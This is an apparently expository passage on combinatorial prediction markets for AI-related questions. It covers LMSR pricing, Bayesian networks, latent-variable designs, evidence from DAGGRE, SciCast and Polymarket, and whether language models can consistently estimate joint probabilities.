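Ten yes/no questions have 1,024 joint outcomes, so with b = $100 the operator of a single market on their combinations can lose at most $693. With ten separate markets, the operator would risk 100 × ln 2, or $69.31, on each, for the same total. Hanson showed more generally that a market on all the combinations costs the operator no more, on average, than a market on the base questions alone. An operator who instead set up a separate $69.31 pool for each of the 1,023 possible contracts of the form "all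 of these events happen" would risk about $70,900.

### Why the prices are hard to compute

To price "accident and law" in a market with 40 yes/no questions, a program that uses the formula directly has to add up terms for about 275 billion joint outcomes. Pennock and Xia give the example of the American college basketball tournament, whose 63 games can turn out in about 9.2 quintillion ways. Exact LMSR pricing over many events is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. No known method computes these prices quickly in every case.

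A *Bayesian network* makes the problem manageable by storing the distribution in pieces. An arrow connects one question to another when the first bears directly on the second, and the network stores only each question's probabilities given the questions that point to it. Suppose export controls affect how many chips a company can buy, the chips affect the size of its next training run, and so on through 20 yes/no questions, each depending directly only on the one before. The first question needs one number and the other 19 need two each, so the network stores 39 numbers instead of 1,048,575.

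The saving depends on an assumption that once people know the size of the training run, also knowing about the export controls doesn't help them predict the answers to later questions in the chain. Conditional bets under the logarithmic rule preserve many such assumptions. In Hanson's example, market prices imply that rain on Wednesday is independent of rain on Monday once Tuesday's weather is known. A bet on Tuesday's rain given Monday's doesn't change that independence.

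Pennock and Xia worked out which bets keep a network's shape. A bet on two questions joined by an arrow usually does, but a bet on two distant questions may not, and the program then has to add an arrow, approximate the bet or refuse it. Adding arrows creates larger clusters of mutually linked questions, and computation grows exponentially with the size of the largest cluster. In *Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming*, Kroer, Dudík and colleagues (2016) instead use modern optimisation software, which they expect can handle typical cases even though the worst ones are intractable.

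The program also has to track how much each trader could lose. Suppose a trader raises the chance of a law given an accident, risking $42, and lowers the chance of a law given no accident, risking $30. Only one of these bets can lose, because either there is an accident or there isn't. A system that simply added the two risks would set aside $72. *Probability and Asset Updating using Bayesian Networks for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Sun and Hanson, 2012) describes a method for finding the trader's true worst case, $42, which frees the other $30 for more bets.

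### What happened when people used these markets

*An experimental test of combinatorial information markets* (Ledyard, Hanson and Ishikida, 2009) compared combinatorial markets in the laboratory with simple markets, with individuals who answered alone under a scoring rule, and with two ways of pooling those individual answers. Participants each held different information. In one set-up, three people forecast three yes/no variables, and in the other, six people forecast eight, which gives 256 joint outcomes. Hanson writes in *Combinatorial Prediction Markets* that laboratory experiments confirmed the approach to be feasible and accurate, though he invented the mechanism. The experiments also used small groups who got their facts from an experimenter, which is very different from a public debate about AI.

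Lahaie, Dudík and colleagues ran a larger test during the 2012 US elections. Their market, described in *A Combinatorial Prediction Market for the U.S. Elections*, let people construct and bet on any of millions of predictions, such as Mitt Romney winning Ohio but losing the presidency. The bets gave detailed estimates of how the results in different races were related. Elections suit this method unusually well because they settle hundreds of closely linked questions in one night.

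DAGGRE, a project run by George Mason University and funded by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, tested linked forecasts on world events. According to Laskey, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Graphical Model Market Maker for Combinatorial Prediction Markets*, it opened in October 2011, added linked forecasts a year later and closed in May 2013. More than 3,000 people made at least one forecast, but on a typical day about 20 people made some 80 forecasts on roughly 100 questions. Hanson, Twardy and colleagues (2013), in *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets*, report that the project paid its users about $3,000 a month, with no reward for accuracy.

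Its successor, SciCast, covered science and technology and opened in November 2013. Laskey, Hanson and colleagues (2015) report in *SciCast* that by the end of 2014 the market had over 10,000 users, about 800 questions and about 200 forecasts a day. Eight hundred questions form 319,600 pairs, so at that rate it would have taken more than four years to make one forecast on each pair. Most pairs have no interesting link and don't need to be covered, but somebody still has to notice the ones that matter.

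On SciCast, small payments for activity produced large spikes in forecasting, while badges and thank-you notes had little effect. From November 2014, SciCast tried rewarding accuracy, with $2,250 in shopping credit for each of the top 15 participants and $225 for each of the next 135.

The two projects showed that the computing works. Their software ran live markets with 600 questions and simulated ones with more than 10,000. The projects are much weaker evidence that links improve forecasts. Their usage totals combine linked and ordinary forecasts, and the 2018 evaluation compares the speed and memory use of algorithms in simulated tournaments, not the accuracy of forecasts with and without links. To measure the benefit, an organiser would have to run the same questions in two markets, one with linked betting and one without.

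Neither project seems to have ended because of poor forecasts. Hanson's *Announcing: SciCast* presents SciCast as DAGGRE's replacement, rebuilt to handle ten times as many users and questions. According to IARPA's *Forecasting Science & Technology (ForeST)*, SciCast belonged to a research programme scheduled to run from June 2013 to June 2015. It went on hiatus after losing that funding, and by January 2016 its organisers still hadn't found the sponsor they hoped for (Wikipedia's *SciCast*). A similar market for AI would therefore need somebody to pay for the answers over many years, and probably for the forecasting too.

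### One hidden factor behind many questions

AI questions are hard to model with a Bayesian network because progress in AI affects nearly all of them, which links them into one large cluster. Adding a question about the pace of progress, with an arrow to each of the others, would break up the cluster, since the others might be nearly independent once the pace is known. Nobody can settle a question about "the pace of AI progress", but a *latent-variable market* includes it as a hidden factor that never settles.

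In *Latent variables for prediction markets*, the pseudonymous writer tailcalled gives four possible signs that AI has learned to code: AI beats the best people on a benchmark, AI wins a programming competition, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson declares on his blog that AI codes better than people, and the number of software engineers falls by half. Suppose separate markets put the average dates of these events five years apart, each with decades of uncertainty. Those forecasts don't show whether the events would follow one another at steady five-year intervals or come in almost any order. Success on the benchmark is a strong warning of job losses only if the events are tightly linked.

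In tailcalled's main design, the hidden factor follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each question keeps its ordinary probability, p, and gains a *loading*, r, between −1 and 1, which measures how closely the question follows the factor. If the factor has the value y, the chance of a "yes" is

Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) + r·y) / √(1 − r²)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Ten questions need ten probabilities and ten loadings, so 20 numbers stand in for the 1,023 of the full joint distribution. The ten probabilities are already there in ordinary markets.

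Ten questions about whether AI will do most of the work in ten office occupations by 2035 might each have a 30% chance of resolving yes and a loading of 0.8 on a factor for the speed of AI progress. If progress is at average speed, the formula gives each question a 19% chance. If it is one standard deviation faster, the chance is 68%, and if it is one standard deviation slower, the chance is about 1%. Averaged over all speeds on the bell curve, the chance is still 30%.

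| | Ten unrelated questions | One hidden factor, loadings of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of each "yes" | 30% | 30% |
| Average number of "yes" answers | 3 | 3 |
| Chance of a second "yes", given a first | 30% | 60% |
| AI takes over none of the ten | 2.8% | 33% |
| AI takes over all ten | 0.0006% | 4.8% |

A government planning for unemployment should prepare differently in the two cases. If the questions are unrelated, it can expect a few occupations to shrink while the others absorb some of the workers. If the questions share a strong common factor, there is a one-in-three chance that nothing on the list happens and about a one-in-twenty chance that all of it happens at once. The government can't learn which case traders expect from ordinary markets priced at 30 cents.

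Traders can bet on the factor or on a loading. A trader who sees evidence of faster progress could move the factor's mean up by half a standard deviation, which would lift all ten questions from 30% to 45%. A question with a loading of only 0.2 would rise to 34%. Someone who knows about accountancy but not about AI could instead bet on how closely accountancy follows the factor.

Payment depends only on the ten real answers. The market pays each trader according to how much their change raised the log of the probability the market gave to the combination that happened. Suppose the market starts by treating the questions as unrelated, and a trader sets all the loadings to 0.8 with b = $100. If AI takes over none of the occupations, the trader gains about $244. If it takes over exactly three, which is more likely under the unrelated model, the trader loses about $123.

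One critic doubted that such a simple model could describe something as complicated as a war. The critic argued that most of the forecasting power would come from people betting directly on what they cared about, and that ordinary markets plus a few conditional ones would work just as well. In reply, tailcalled conceded that conditional markets are better for automatically updating one forecast when another changes. The hidden factor is meant to let people forecast something that has no objective definition and still get a score.

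That reply is persuasive for a vague outcome like "rapid AI progress", which a panel would otherwise have to decide by vote. But the critic is right that a single factor can badly misdescribe how outcomes go together. Two outcomes that each have a loading of 0.8 on the factor must tend to happen together. Yet Google and Anthropic can't both be *first* to build AGI, however fast progress is. Even when two outcomes can both happen, a single factor for speed can't represent a law that becomes more likely after moderate progress but less likely after an AI company has grown too powerful to regulate.

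Models with more numbers can represent more.

| Description of ten yes/no questions | Numbers needed | Links it can hold |
|---|---|---|
| Separate markets | 10 | None |
| One hidden factor | 20 | Those that come from one shared cause |
| Network in which each question depends directly on at most two earlier ones | 35 | Those that follow the arrows |
| A link for each pair | 55 | Any link between two questions |
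| Full joint distribution | 1,023 | All |

In *ParlayMarket*, Rana, Nadkarni and colleagues (2026) propose the version with 55 numbers. Their program learns the link between each pair of questions from ordinary trades and from bets on combinations, and each trade updates every price. They prove that prices converge to the best description possible using only links between pairs, and that the operator's expected loss from learning the links grows no faster than the square of the number of questions.

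Looking at questions in pairs can still miss important links. In the earlier laboratory example, the questions could be whether the model scores high, whether the laboratory's policy is to rush out high-scoring models and hold back low-scoring ones, and whether it releases the model before July. Any two answers determine the third, but if yes and no are equally likely for each question, every pair looks unrelated. The model with 55 numbers would therefore treat all three questions as independent.

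Latent-variable markets also have practical drawbacks. In tailcalled's design, traders can't easily sell a position, a market needs at least three questions to pin down the factor, and the label has to say whether a high value means fast or slow progress. The proposal came with working demonstration code and an offer of up to $10,000 towards building it, and there were discussions with people at Metaculus. In a later review, tailcalled was less excited about the idea and wrote "if this ever gets implemented". No major platform seems to have adopted it.

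### What separate markets give away

Existing kinds of markets can reveal some links, because traders can profit when the prices of related contracts contradict each other. Suppose that in a market on which company will have the best AI model at the end of the year, buying one contract on each non-American company costs 4 cents in total. In another market, on which country's company will have the best model, a "United States" contract costs 90 cents. A trader who buys all these contracts for 94 cents is certain to receive $1. Such trades, called *arbitrage*, push the two markets towards agreement.

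Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, looked for such cases on Polymarket among markets that settled between April 2024 and April 2025. They estimate that traders made about $39.6 million from arbitrage, but nearly all of it came from inconsistent prices within a single market, such as when "yes" and "no" together cost less than $1.

Links between markets were much rarer. A language model compared 46,360 pairs of markets about the US election and flagged 1,576 as dependent. Only 13 pairs remained after an automatic check and a manual review. Traders earned about $95,000 from them, or 0.24% of the total. Among 2,267 other pairs, on subjects including technology, the researchers found none that met their definition.

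The search probably missed some AI contracts, because it compared only markets on the same subject with the same end date. "AGI before 2028" should never cost more than "AGI before 2031", but the search would not have compared those markets because they end three years apart. The definition also covered only strict logical links, whereas in most of the interesting links between AI outcomes, one outcome only makes another more or less likely. Arbitrage doesn't force the price of a contract on a licensing law to agree with the price of a contract on an accident. Even perfect arbitrage would ensure only that at least one joint distribution fits all the prices, and usually many do.

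Parlays, which are bets on several events at once, directly price the links between those events. Kalshi and Polymarket mostly handle them through *requests for quotes*, in which a trader names a combination and professional dealers reply with prices from their own models. In a sample of Kalshi markets of similar size, Rana and colleagues found that the average gap between buying and selling prices was 11.89 cents for combinations and 5.12 cents for single events. If a combination's true chance is 9%, with an 11.89-cent gap most of the information its price could give is lost.

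Since dealers don't work from one shared joint distribution, their quotes can also imply impossible probabilities. Rana and colleagues found quotes for "A and B" above the price of A or of B alone. The simplest alternative is to multiply the single prices, but this ignores any link between the questions. For two of the office questions above, it would quote 9 cents for a combination worth 18, and traders could keep buying at that price because the program doesn't use their bets to adjust for the link.

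Most of Kalshi's trading is on sports, so few of these combinations are likely to involve AI. An exchange could make them more informative by publishing the implied conditional probability beside each price. For example, if a contract on both events trades at 18 cents and the contracts on each event trade at 30 cents, the page could show that traders give the second event a 60% chance if the first happens.

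### Asking AI systems about the combinations

No market will attract traders to 1,023 combinations, but a language model can answer a question about each in minutes. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes training models on very large numbers of forecasting questions, partly to match prediction markets on a much wider range of subjects. The case for using such systems to estimate the links between AI outcomes depends on how accurate they are and whether their answers are consistent with one another.

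AI forecasting systems are already useful on single questions. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that did about as well as superforecasters on ForecastBench, a continually updated test. On 1,610 harder questions from a prediction market, it was slightly less accurate than the market price, but an average of the two was more accurate than the price alone. Dominus (2026) is more sceptical in *The Copier Line*, noting that of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested by August 2026, none beat the market price it was given by more than luck could explain, and 442 did worse. That comparison matters for questions that combine outcomes, such as "accident and law", because a model usually has no market price to start from when answering them.

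Language models' forecasts have often been inconsistent. Lee and colleagues cite reports that when a candidate must lose either by April or after April, the models often give the two outcomes probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Researchers have since built a test around ten rules that sensible probabilities must obey. For example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite must sum to 100%, and rewording a question shouldn't change the answer. Most of this evidence concerns models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

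Asking about combinations of outcomes gives a model many more chances to contradict itself. Suppose it forecasts a 20% chance of an accident and a 30% chance of a law, then puts the chance of the law at 54% if there is an accident and 35% if there isn't. Given the 20% chance of an accident, the last two answers imply a 38.8% chance of the law, not 30%. With ten questions and 1,023 combinations, nobody would spot such conflicts by eye.

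One remedy is to ask related questions together. When the winner of a Metaculus contest for bots had to forecast whether the economy would first shrink in the autumn, it also asked its model about the winter and summer. A stricter remedy is to ask only for the numbers that define a joint distribution and calculate everything else from them. For the accident and the law, three numbers are enough, such as 20% for the accident, 54% for the law after an accident and 24% for the law without one. The overall chance of the law must then be 30%. For ten questions, a network like the one in the table would need 35 answers instead of 1,023.

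Answers calculated from the same distribution can't contradict one another, but they can all be wrong. A model that overestimates how much an accident would influence Congress will produce a consistent distribution that repeats this mistake throughout. Copies of one model, or several models with similar training, may share the mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence.

An organiser can test whether a model captures the links between outcomes by using groups of related questions that settle within a few weeks, such as questions about model releases, benchmark scores and company announcements. The model gives a joint distribution for each group. The organiser then compares its log score on the combination that happened with the score the model's single forecasts would get if the outcomes were treated as independent. If the joint distribution scores better over many groups, it contains some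 information about the links. If it scores worse, readers would do better to use only the single forecasts.

A model that passed could also make a combinatorial market cheaper to run. Hanson showed that an operator minimises the expected subsidy by starting prices at their best estimate of the joint distribution. If the model's estimates were good, the operator could start from them instead of treating every question as independent, and pay traders only for improving on them. In a market as thinly traded as SciCast, this would also give pairs of questions that nobody had traded on a more sensible joint price than the product of their separate prices.
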